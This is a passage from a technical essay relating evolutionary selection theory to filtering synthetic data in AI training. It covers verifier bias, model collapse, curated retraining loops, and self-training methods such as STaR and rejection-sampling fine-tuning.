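The third signal is the model's own preference, with each answer weighted by its frequency. The replicator equation allows this because fitness can depend on the makeup of the population, as it does in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009). Each round squares the odds of a correct answer, so they fall from 1:4 to 1:16, or about 6% correct. If the model had started with 60% correct answers, the odds would have risen from 3:2 to 9:4, or about 69% correct.

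| Signal | Correct at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| External verifier | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| The answer's own frequency | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| The answer's own frequency | 60% | 69% | 84% |

The verifier raises the share of correct answers from any starting point above zero. Self-weighting raises it only if the correct answer is already ahead, and otherwise lowers it. In Bayesian terms, self-weighting counts the model's prior twice, the second time as if it were new evidence. Self-weighting increases agreement whether accuracy rises or falls. In the run where accuracy falls from 20% to 6%, the chance that two outputs match rises from 68% to 89%. Similarly, Gilestro's simulated agents converged on a confident but wrong consensus when they were scored only on conformity. Gilestro notes that this failure is built into the setup,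 since a rule that scores agreement will produce agreement.

Self-weighting does better when the errors are scattered. If the correct answer has 20% and sixteen different wrong answers have 5% each, the correct answer's share rises to 50% after one round and 94% after two. The correct answer has to be the most common one, but it doesn't need a majority. The results of experiments on majority voting therefore depend heavily on whether a model's wrong answers match.

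The second round also depends on the verifier's mistakes being independent of those in the first. Suppose the outputs are programs and the verifier is a fixed set of unit tests that always returns the same verdict on the same program. The share of correct programs still reaches 69% after the first round. But the next model produces only copies of programs that passed, including the wrong ones, and all of them pass again. The share stays at 69% until somebody adds new tests or the model produces new programs, because repeating a test removes random mistakes but not verifier bias.

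### How much information does a round of selection add?

Frank measures the information that a population gains from selection by how far its distribution moves. In bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p) = \sum_x p'(x)\,\log_2\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}$$

If a filter passes a fraction $a$ of the outputs, the ratio $p'(x)/p(x)$ is $1/a$ for every survivor, so the sum is $\log_2(1/a)$. Keeping half the outputs gives one bit, and keeping one in a thousand gives about ten. A perfect verifier would give the model with 20% correct answers 2.3 bits in the first round and none in the second, because every output would then pass.

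(Frank himself prefers to add the divergences in both directions, because their sum equals the rise in mean log fitness. That sum is infinite for a filter that rejects anything outright, so the one-way measure is more useful for rejection sampling.)

A model can gain bits without becoming more accurate. The self-weighting model moved by 0.12 bits as it went from 20% correct to 6%. Frank states explicitly that this kind of information is independent of what the distribution is about, and the two-way measure is the same if selection runs backwards. The bits measure how strongly a filter acted, but whether the model learned something true depends on what determined the filter's selections.

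The idea that selection accumulates information dates back at least to Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). Kimura defined the genetic information in an organism as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He showed that adaptive evolution accumulates this information in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness that a population loses while a better-adapted gene replaces an older one. He estimated that about $10^8$ bits (around 12 megabytes) had accumulated in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, or about one bit every five years.

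*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines information more generally, by comparing the outcomes a population reaches under selection with those it would reach by mutation and drift alone. DNA has four letters, so if selection reliably fixes one letter at a position, it contributes two bits. The human genome has about three billion positions and could hold at most six billion bits, but it probably holds far less because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

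They also prove a limit on how fast a population can gain information. In each generation, an asexual population gains at most its size times a cost of selection, and this cost never exceeds the variance in relative fitness. The limit doubles in a sexual population where selection acts on both parents. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024) credits MacKay with showing that populations gain information faster with recombination than with asexual reproduction.

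Evolution needs copying as well as selection, partly because copying lets the effects of selection accumulate over many rounds. Fixing twenty DNA positions takes 40 bits. To fix them all in a single round, selection would have to find one random sequence in about a trillion. Twenty rounds that each keep one sequence in four also add up to 40 bits, because the survivors pass on the positions that are already right. Mutation or recombination must keep supplying variants at the remaining positions, and each partial success must be fitter than the sequences without it, or selection can't favor it in the earlier rounds.

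### When chance outweighs selection

The replicator equation gives the expected change, but a real generation is a finite sample. Kimura worked out in 1962 how often a favoured variant takes over despite drift. For a single copy with a relative advantage $s$ in an asexual population of size $n$, the probability is approximately

$$u = \frac{1 - e^{-2s}}{1 - e^{-2ns}}$$

Without any advantage, the probability is just $1/n$. For an advantage of 1%, the formula gives:

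| Population size $n$ | $ns$ | Chance of takeover | Chance without the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.01% |

The advantage makes almost no difference in a population of ten, but it makes takeover about 200 times as likely in a population of ten thousand. The product $ns$ therefore has to be well above 1 before selection dominates drift. Hledík and colleagues find the same boundary for information in a model of one position with two variants. Selection contributes almost no information when $ns$ is small and close to one bit when it is large, and the contribution rises most steeply around $ns = 1$.

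Even in a large population, a variant with a 1% advantage that starts as a single copy disappears 98% of the time. It is most likely to be lost while it is rare. Once it reaches 100 copies in a population of ten thousand, it has an 86% chance of taking over.

Drift has little effect on common answers under the verifier above, which favours correct answers by a factor of nine. It has more effect on rare outputs and on qualities that only slightly affect a verdict. For example, a grader who accepts clear explanations 1% more often than muddled ones selects only weakly for clarity, so clarity can easily be lost when the training set is small.

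Weak selection can achieve a lot when it acts on many genes at once. An organism can have only so many offspring, so selecting on more genes leaves each with a smaller advantage and a less certain outcome. But according to *The “New Synthesis”* (2022), the expected total number of favourable substitutions is highest when selection biases each one slightly. Hledík and colleagues likewise find that weak selection on individual genes needs the least variation in fitness per bit of information.

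Selection does not explain all evolutionary change. In *Recent development of the neutral theory viewed from the Wrightian tradition* (1991), Kimura argued that drift and mutation are the main causes of evolution at the molecular level. Much of the difference between two species' DNA may therefore have nothing to do with adaptation.

### Selection needs something to choose from

If $p(x) = 0$, the replicator equation gives $p'(x) = 0$ however large $w(x)$ is, so even a perfect proof checker cannot select a proof that nobody has written.

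Language models normally give every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so even a very unlikely output has a probability above zero. But filtering can only select the correct output if it appears among the samples. If that output has a probability of one in a million and developers draw a thousand samples, the chance that it appears is only about 0.1%. Coverage, the share of problems on which the model produces at least one correct output in a given number of samples, therefore limits how many problems a round of filtering can directly help with.

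A successor may still solve some of the others by generalising from the outputs that passed. The filter adds no new variation, but this generalisation can, as mutation and recombination do in evolution.

### Selection uses up variety

Selection also reduces the variety that it depends on. For fixed fitnesses, the replicator equation implies that mean fitness rises by exactly

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

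which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the verifier example, the mean fitness is the acceptance rate. It starts at 0.26, the variance is 0.1024, and so the next acceptance rate is $0.26 + 0.1024/0.26 \approx 0.65$. Once all outputs are equally fit, the variance is zero and the improvement stops.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people do the selecting. Users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures for each prompt, and a public dataset records which ones they chose to enlarge. In the paper's idealised loop, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much people like output $x$. The next model trains only on the picks. As $K$ grows, this process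 approaches the replicator equation with $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$. Selection is weaker when $K$ is small, because no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round.

In the large-$K$ limit, $t$ rounds give

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Small differences in reward therefore lead to exponentially growing differences in probability. If one output's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, then after a hundred rounds its probability relative to the other's has grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises to its maximum while the variance of $e^{r}$ falls to zero. If the initial model gives any probability to the highest-reward outputs, the loop converges on those outputs, in their original proportions. All other outputs disappear, including ones that people liked almost as much.

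The same formula describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Running the curation loop for $t$ rounds is equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so the penalty weakens with each round.

How much variety selection removes depends on the reward. With unlimited samples, a checker that gives every correct proof the same score keeps all the correct proofs, elegant or clumsy. With finite samples, their proportions drift at random because the checker gives none of them an advantage. Filtering speeds up this drift if it makes the training set smaller.

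Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward did not target a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

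### More than one preference

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that a model can converge on one taste even when its users disagree. The paper represents disagreement as random differences in taste, added separately to each candidate output, which average out into a single utility. Without reference data, the retraining loop converges on the outputs with the highest utility. The loop is also unstable, because a slight change in the rewards can produce a very different final model. Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution can stabilise it.

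*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) gets a different result by keeping the preferences separate. For each pick, the loop applies one reward with probability $q$ and another with probability $1-q$. Suppose the two rewards favour entirely different outputs, and the candidates always include some that each reward favours. Outputs favoured by the first reward then make up a share $q$ of the next training set, even if they had become rare. A population spread over two habitats that each support a fixed number of adults keeps two specialised types in the same way.

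Falahati and colleagues prove that the model settles near this mixture if the initial model already produces both groups' favourites, the two sets of favourites are well separated, and all other outputs lose share in every round. In the ideal case, the mixture is also a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing a gain between parties with unequal influence. If the first group gets a share $\alpha$ of the outputs, its gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the other group's to $1-\alpha$. The solution maximises $\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q}$, which happens at $\alpha = q$.

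A repeat of the photograph experiment used up to five preferences, each for a different class, and measured variety by the entropy of the classes. With one preference, the output had about as much variety as a single class. With two equal preferences, it had as much as three equally common classes, and with five preferences, about as much as five. But when the two preferences had weights of 30% and 70%, the output was almost entirely one class.

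Having few candidates to choose from could explain why a minority preference fails. If a group's favourites make up a small share $\alpha$ of the outputs, a set of $K$ candidates contains one with probability about $K\alpha$. The group makes the choice a fraction $q$ of the time, so its favourites' share in the next round is about $qK\alpha$, and they recover only if $qK$ is greater than 1. With two candidates at a time, a 30% minority has $qK = 0.6$ and would lose its favourites altogether.

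Falahati and colleagues present plural curation as a way to preserve diversity without real data. It still needs an external signal to supply the preferences, and it cannot bring back outputs the model no longer produces.

### Does selection preserve deeper structure?

Besides variety, a corpus can lose patterns that span more words than fit in a simple model's context. Riis studies what happens to these patterns when $n$-gram agents look $L$ words ahead before they publish, and so work with blocks of $r = n + L$ words.

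Riis calls a corpus $n$-shallow if an $n$-gram model fitted to it would generate the same $r$-word blocks without looking ahead. In a corpus of five-word lines where each line's last word rhymes with its first, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it cannot reproduce the rhyme reliably. The corpus is therefore not 3-shallow, and an agent that considers the whole line has an advantage.

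Riis's Theorem 2 describes which corpora can remain stable under a given publication rule. If agents publish whatever they find likely, with no standard beyond the existing statistics, the stable corpora are exactly the $n$-shallow ones. The longer patterns that made looking ahead worthwhile fade until it makes no difference.

If text is selected by a normative standard that demands structure no $n$-gram model can produce, such as the rhyme, that structure persists and the corpus stays a positive distance from the text the $n$-gram model would generate. For an alphabet of $s$ symbols and $L$ steps of lookahead, this distance is at most $L \log_2 s$ bits. With five symbols and two steps, the maximum is about 4.6 bits.

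Filtering alone does not guarantee this. In another run on Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis filtered out words that would soon lead the trigram model into contexts it had never seen. The model could continue longer without falling back on shorter contexts, but its text became more repetitive. That filter selected for text the model could already continue, unlike the rhyme rule, which would select for something the model could not reliably produce by itself.

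The theorem concerns idealised $n$-gram agents, and its result for normative standards covers soft rules, under which a near miss still has some chance of publication. It does not cover arbitrary hard filters that reject every failure. The standard need not be a good one, so an editor who insists on a pointless rhyme scheme will preserve it.

Even selection by a good standard can remove something useful. Riis points out that a record containing only finished proofs and working programs is easier to imitate, but someone learning to search for a proof or debug a program may need to see the failed attempts.

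## Does filtering the same output reverse the decline?

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, ran the same retraining loop with and without a filter, which is the most direct test of what the filter contributes. Their model was a variational autoencoder that draws handwritten digits, and they deliberately started with a poor one, trained on only 500 real images. The filter used a discriminator, a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the current model generated new digits, the discriminator scored them for realism, and the next model trained only on the top 10%. In the comparison loop, the next model trained on unfiltered output.

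Yi and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of real and generated images after an image-recognition network has processed them. A lower score means a closer match. The filtered loop improved quickly and then levelled off. Its best score was 21.17, after 40 rounds, while a model trained directly on 60,000 real images scored 17.56. In the unfiltered loop, the digits deteriorated badly and lost variety.

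The filter took the top 10% of each digit separately. Otherwise the digits that are easiest to draw would have dominated the selection, much as the classes became unequal when Ferbach and colleagues rewarded a classifier's confidence. This kept the ten digits balanced but did not preserve variety within each digit. Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to the discriminator rejecting the harder kinds of image too often.

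In their second test, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. They first fine-tuned it on an eighth of a standard collection of articles and human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the current model summarised the training articles, and they trained the next model on the best eighth of the summaries. With this filter, the score on new articles rose for several rounds and levelled off. Without it, the score fluctuated around its starting value, so there was no decline to reverse.

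The verifier in the news test compared each generated summary with the human-written summary of the same article and ranked it by ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the two share. The generator had never trained on most of those human summaries, but anyone who has them could train on them directly. The final test also used ROUGE-1, so it shows that the model's wording moved closer to that of human writers, but not necessarily that its summaries improved.

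### What one round of filtering does

Yi and colleagues explain these results with a theory of linear regression, which they reduce to the simpler problem of estimating the mean of a bell curve. Suppose the real measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the first model averages $n_0$ of them. Its expected squared error is $1/n_0$. The model then generates numbers around its estimate with the same standard deviation, a verifier keeps those that fall between two fixed limits, and the next model averages the numbers that were kept.

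This pulls the estimate toward the middle of the verifier's interval. If the estimate is too far to the right, more of the right-hand tail falls outside the limits, and the survivors average further to the left. Estimates that began too high or too low therefore end up closer together, which reduces the variance. But if the middle of the interval is not the true mean, the pull also introduces a bias. Leaving out some smaller terms, the expected squared error after one round is

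$$\frac{v}{n_1} + \frac{v^2}{n_0} + b^2$$

where $n_1$ is the number of survivors, $v$ is their variance (always below 1), and $b$ is how far one round would move an estimate that was already correct. The first term disappears if the model generates enough data. The second is smaller than the original error, and the third is the price of an inaccurate verifier.

For example, a verifier might accept only numbers between −1 and 1. If the true mean is 0, then $v$ is about 0.29 and $b$ is zero, so a round with plenty of generated data leaves only about 8% of the original squared error. If the true mean is 0.2, the filter would move a correct estimate by 0.14, which adds 0.02 to the squared error. Filtering still improves a model based on ten real measurements, whose squared error falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, but it worsens one based on a hundred, whose squared error rises from 0.01 to about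 0.02. Whether a verifier helps therefore depends on how accurate the model already is.

### Why the loop settles on the verifier's standard

Over many rounds, the estimate follows the rule

$$\theta_{k+1} = T(\theta_k) + \text{noise}$$

Without a filter, $T$ is the identity map, $T(\theta) = \theta$, so nothing moves the estimate toward the truth. With the filter, $T$ is a contraction, which means it shrinks the distance between any two estimates by at least a fixed proportion. Repeated rounds therefore converge to the same estimate from any starting point.

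That point is the middle of the verifier's interval, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". Suppose the interval runs from −1 to 1, the true mean is 0.2, and the first estimate is 0.5. If each round generates so much data that noise is negligible, the loop goes as follows:

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
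| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.20 |

The estimate passes close to the truth as it moves toward the verifier's centre. Filtering therefore looks very successful after one round, but most of the gain disappears with further rounds. This is the simplest form of verifier bias, and it can occur even when the model does not search for weaknesses in the verifier.

A stricter verifier with the same centre brings the estimate to the same value in fewer rounds. Even a verifier centred exactly on the truth needs several rounds, because each one removes only part of the error. The number of accepted samples also has to keep growing, or the remaining noise will keep moving the estimate around the centre. A verifier that rejects only values above a limit has no centre, so the estimate drifts downward without bound. Similarly, if an editor rejected articles only for being too long, articles would keep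 getting shorter.

The digit experiment shows the same reversal on a different measure. Besides FID, Yi and colleagues tracked a loss based on how probable the model makes real test images. This loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending at about 111 whether they added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images per round, compared with 92 for the model trained on 60,000 real images. Meanwhile, the digits kept getting sharper and FID kept improving. The discriminator favored images that looked real, so the model got better at producing them but somewhat worse at representing the full range of real handwriting.

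The theory assumes that the parameters have one correct setting and that the spread of the generated data never changes. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for natural language. Because the theory holds the spread fixed, it cannot represent a loss of variety, which matters for the counter-case below.

### How much knowledge came in with the discriminator?

The filtered digit loop had indirect access to 120 times as much real data as the unfiltered one, because the strongest discriminator had learned from 60,000 real images, while the generator started with 500. Some of the filtered loop's improvement must come from this extra data.

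Yi and colleagues varied the number of real images given to the discriminator and to the generator. Discriminators that had seen more real images produced larger improvements, while weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline. When the generator started with 1,000 to 4,000 real images, the filter brought early gains. When it started with all 60,000, the filter did not improve FID, but it prevented the severe decline of the unfiltered loop.

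In that last case, the discriminator was trained on no real images beyond those the generator was also trained on, yet it preserved what the generator had learned. Its standard came from the original data and stayed fixed as the model changed, so it partly substituted for keeping that data. Improving the generator, however, required a verifier with information the generator lacked.

Still, this is better evidence for selection than the bit-string experiment of Zenil and colleagues, in which the verifier supplied true bits. In this experiment, no new real images entered the training set. Outside knowledge came only from decisions about which of the model's own images to keep, each carrying at most one bit. Training directly on the 60,000 images would have been better. Filtering makes more sense when the knowledge is not available as training data, for instance when people can recognise a good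 answer more easily than they can write one.

### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability $p$, and the verifier keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

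$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, a student below the threshold becomes perfectly accurate, and one above it learns the opposite of the correct rule. The change is abrupt because this student is a linear classifier, which has to fit one simple rule to all the examples. A model that copied its training examples exactly would reproduce the remaining errors, but the classifier averages them out as long as they are in the minority.

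Random selection has $\phi = \psi$, so it works only if the generator is right more than half the time. The verifier from the previous section, which accepted 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, has a threshold of 0.9, so a student could learn perfectly from a generator that was wrong 80% of the time.

Feng and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise how a matrix stretches space, and a computer can calculate them exactly. The first model, the generator, learned from 200,000 solved examples and then gave answers within 1% of the correct values about 20% of the time. The researchers trained a new model from scratch on the generator's answers for up to 10 million new matrices. Without a filter, the new model did worse than the generator,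 although it had 50 times as many examples. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

They then weakened the verifier by having it accept some wrong answers. The new model began to beat the generator at a $p_\star$ of around 0.65, so the verifier could accept about 54% of wrong answers and still be useful. The theory predicts that this threshold will be close to the generator's error rate. Feng and colleagues regard 0.65 as close, but an accuracy of 20% implies an error rate nearer 0.8. The theory may be too pessimistic here because it allows only one wrong answer per question, whereas errors in eigenvalues are scattered and so easier to outvote.

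When Feng and colleagues had the generator produce 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60% of the time. But the candidate it assigned the highest probability was correct only 19% of the time, slightly less often than when it produced a single answer. The filter could therefore select correct answers that the model often failed to rank first.

Training on more filtered data can produce a worse student. In simulations with one of the weaker verifiers, a student trained on about 10,000 accepted examples outperformed students trained on more. This fits the trade-off in Yi and colleagues' theory, in which extra data reduces random error but not the verifier's bias.

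#### A better writer can be a worse judge

Feng and colleagues also ran a single round of the news-summary task with Llama-2, a larger language model from Meta, and compared four ways of choosing its summaries. Training on randomly selected summaries gave a worse model than the generator when the amount of data was the same, and one nearly as good when there was more. Selecting summaries by their overlap with the human ones worked best. Training on an eighth of the data, chosen this way, gave a better score than training on all the human summaries, though here too the filter and the test used the same measure.

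The other two judges were Llama-2 itself and a version of the newer Llama-3 that wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Each kept the summaries it gave the highest probability. Selection by Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama-2 produced a model better than the original generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from, and note that the larger pool of articles also provided new information. A judge's own skill at the task is a poor guide to how well it selects, so it is better to measure how often it accepts good and bad outputs from the particular generator.

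In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin and colleagues (2025) ask how much outside help a loop needs to keep improving. They compare the loop to boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier from rules only slightly better than chance. Boosting works because each new rule concentrates on the cases that earlier rules got wrong. Similarly, a little external labelling in each round can be enough, and it helps more when it goes to the hardest examples. Yi and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a reliable, fixed measure of quality, so it is stronger evidence that help can be scarce than that it can be biased.

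#### Even an exact verifier can be too strict

One might expect that with a perfectly accurate verifier, a stricter threshold would always be better. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, show that it isn't, again for linear regression. In their model, as with the checked answers used to train reasoning models, the verifier knows exactly how wrong each answer is, and it accepts those with an error of at most $\delta$. The error in an answer has two parts:

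$$\text{error} = \text{the model's systematic error on this question} + \text{random noise}$$

An answer can pass the filter for two reasons. The noise may cancel the systematic error by chance, so the accepted answer contains a correction that the next model can learn. Or the model may already have been accurate on the question, so the next model learns almost nothing from the answer.

Which reason dominates depends on how much the answers vary. If the standard deviation of the noise, $\tilde\sigma$, is large compared with the threshold, $\delta$, one round of retraining multiplies the inherited error by a factor on the order of $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$. Halving the threshold then cuts this error by a factor of about 16, provided that enough answers still pass. If the noise is smaller than the threshold, and the threshold is smaller than the model's typical error, the filter mostly selects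 questions on which the model was already right, and the inherited error hardly changes. Too much noise is also harmful, because the accepted answers become few and erratic, so an intermediate amount is best. With enough noise and a tight enough threshold, repeated retraining shrinks the initial error by a constant factor per round.

Filtering too strictly can be harmful when retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computation. The frozen parameters keep their errors, which disturb the estimates of the others. A stricter threshold leaves fewer answers to average out this disturbance, so beyond a certain point the total error rises again.

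The news-summary tests fit this theory badly. Both models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each produced only one summary per article and the filter could choose only among articles. A linear model retrained on any sufficiently varied subset of its own noiseless answers would recover exactly its previous parameters, but the language models improved. Perhaps the summaries that scored well shared features that carried over to other articles, which a linear model can't represent.

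### When filtering speeds up the collapse

The verifiers discussed so far judged each output against a reasonably complete standard. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study verifiers whose standard covers only part of what the model should produce. For example, a hospital or bank that cannot pool its data with others might check synthetic records against its own unrepresentative sample.

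Their theory considers a training loop that keeps all its old data. Without a filter, the loop's error stays bounded. With a filter that always keeps the fraction of new outputs closest to some target, the model's mean moves to the target and its variance falls to zero, even though the original data stays in the training set.

A one-dimensional example shows why keeping the old data does not help. Suppose the model is already centred on the target and the filter keeps the quarter of its outputs closest to the target. These have only about 3% of the model's variance. A new batch makes up about $1/t$ of the data in round $t$, so each round removes nearly $1/t$ of the remaining variance, and after 100 rounds about 1% is left. Sampling errors have a limited total effect in this loop, but the filter reduces the variance in every round, and its effect falls only as $1/t$, so the variance shrinks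 toward zero.

The filter of Yi and colleagues does not cause this narrowing because its limits are fixed and the spread of the data is assumed to be constant. Here the model relearns its spread from the survivors, and the filter again keeps the most typical quarter of whatever remains, so the population keeps narrowing even after it meets the standard.

Qiao and colleagues also ran the loop with diffusion models on three collections of photographs. The initial model learned from 50,000 images, and each round kept a quarter of the generated candidates and added them to a pool, from which the next model drew its training data. Ten parties held separate parts of the real data to use as references. When one filter had only aeroplanes as its reference, the variety of the output fell rapidly. The following FID scores after ten rounds come from runs with a skewed reference (lower is better):

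| Selection | Ten classes of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ten classes, larger photographs (STL-10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| Closest to the average of the reference | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| Matching the spread of the reference | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Closest to the centres of clusters in the generated images | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| Scores from all ten parties combined | 71 | 65 | 69 |

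On the first two collections, both filters that used the skewed reference did worse than picking images at random. The filter based on clusters did slightly better than random, probably because it spread its choices over the generated images. All the filters helped with faces, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to faces being so alike that even a biased sample captures their basic structure. When every party's reference was representative, filtering slowed the collapse.

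The combined scores in the last row come from a method that lets the parties compare the generated images with all their data without revealing any of it. This method kept more variety than the others, though all of them used the same generator and rejection rate. The narrow reference was also external, in the sense that the model had no influence over it. The model's drift therefore couldn't change that reference, but it was still incomplete.

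A filter's standard can also start out sound and get worse because it depends on the retraining loop's own output. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) examine a filter that selects variables rather than examples. When statisticians have thousands of gene measurements but few samples, they often keep only the genes most strongly related to the outcome before fitting a model. If the previous model supplies the outcomes, the ranking of genes drifts from the one real outcomes would give, and the filter begins to discard relevant genes. In an experiment with 4,088 genes and 71 samples, predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real outcomes, because it could not use genes the filter had already removed.

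### A filter that did not know the answer

People can take the place of the models in such a loop. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, taught volunteers an invented language whose words named pictures of moving shapes. The 27 pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and the original words were random. Each volunteer studied the names for about half the pictures and then named all of them. Those answers became the study material for the next volunteer in each ten-person chain.

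The languages became easier to learn, mostly because they lost words. In one chain, a single word came to cover everything that moved sideways. This was orderly, but it made the language nearly useless for telling the pictures apart.

In a second experiment, Kirby and his colleagues filtered the answers before passing them on. If a volunteer had used one word for several pictures, the researchers removed all but one of those pictures from the next person's study material. The volunteers did not know about the filtering. The languages again became easier to learn, but this time they kept many different words, and the words developed parts. In one language, the beginning of a word indicated the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement, so a newcomer could work out the names of pictures they had not seen.

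This filter only removed ambiguity. Unlike the discriminator trained on 60,000 digits, it contained no examples of a good language and could not distinguish structured words from random ones. The easiest way to make a language learnable is to have fewer words, and the filter prevented that. The structure came from the volunteers' tendency to generalise from the words they had studied.

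## How do language models improve by training on their own checked answers?

The answer key to a set of maths problems contains much more information than Kirby's filter did, but it doesn't show how to reach the answers. A language model can write those steps itself. It generates many solutions, a program compares their final answers with the key, and developers train the next model on the solutions whose answers match.

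### Generate, check, keep, retrain

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced an early version of this loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in *STaR* (2022). They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples that showed it how to write out its reasoning before answering. In each round, they kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned GPT-J on it, and used the resulting model to generate the next batch of reasoning and answers. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J each time, rather than the latest model, to limit overfitting.

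One of the tasks was addition. To add 47 and 85, the model writes a scratchpad that works from right to left: 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1; the answer is 132. If the model omits the first carry, it gets 122 and the scratchpad fails the check. In the basic version of the method, the problem then adds no training example to that round.

In the full version, the model gets a second attempt with the correct answer, 132, in the prompt as a hint. If its new scratchpad also ends in 132, it enters the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalisation. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $r$ the reasoning, Bayes' theorem gives

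$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

Filtering unlimited unaided attempts would produce exactly the distribution on the left. The hint is meant to let the model sample from that distribution directly, which saves a lot of computation when correct answers are rare.

At first, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One round of training on its own checked answers, with hints, raised its accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of all sums of up to five digits right. Without hints, it did poorly on each length of sum until it had mastered the next shorter length. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, solved too few sums to start improving.

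The method also worked on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7% after more than 30 rounds.

The answer key was more useful as a filter than as training data, unlike the real images used to train the digit discriminator. When Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J on the answers without any reasoning, it scored only 60.0% on CommonsenseQA and 5.8% on GSM8K. Filtering with the key worked better because it kept intermediate reasoning steps that the key didn't contain.

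#### One round with many attempts

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tested a simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on human-written solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 solutions per problem. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or with arithmetic mistakes that a Python program could detect. They kept one solution for each distinct list of equations and fine-tuned the original model once on these and the human solutions.

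This raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, from 35.9% to 41.7%, but the 33-billion model stayed at about 54.5%. On average, the larger model got 89 of its 100 solutions right, but they contained only 2.8 distinct lists of equations, compared with 5.3 for the smallest model. By the measure from the section on selection, a filter that passes 89% of the larger model's outputs supplies about 0.17 bits, while one that passes 53% of the smallest model's supplies 0.9. Yuan and colleagues say the larger model didn't improve because its solutions lacked variety, since it had largely memorised the human ones. Pooling solutions from several models raised the smallest model's accuracy to about 49% and the 33-billion model's to 57.9%, which supports their explanation.

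#### Several rounds with larger models

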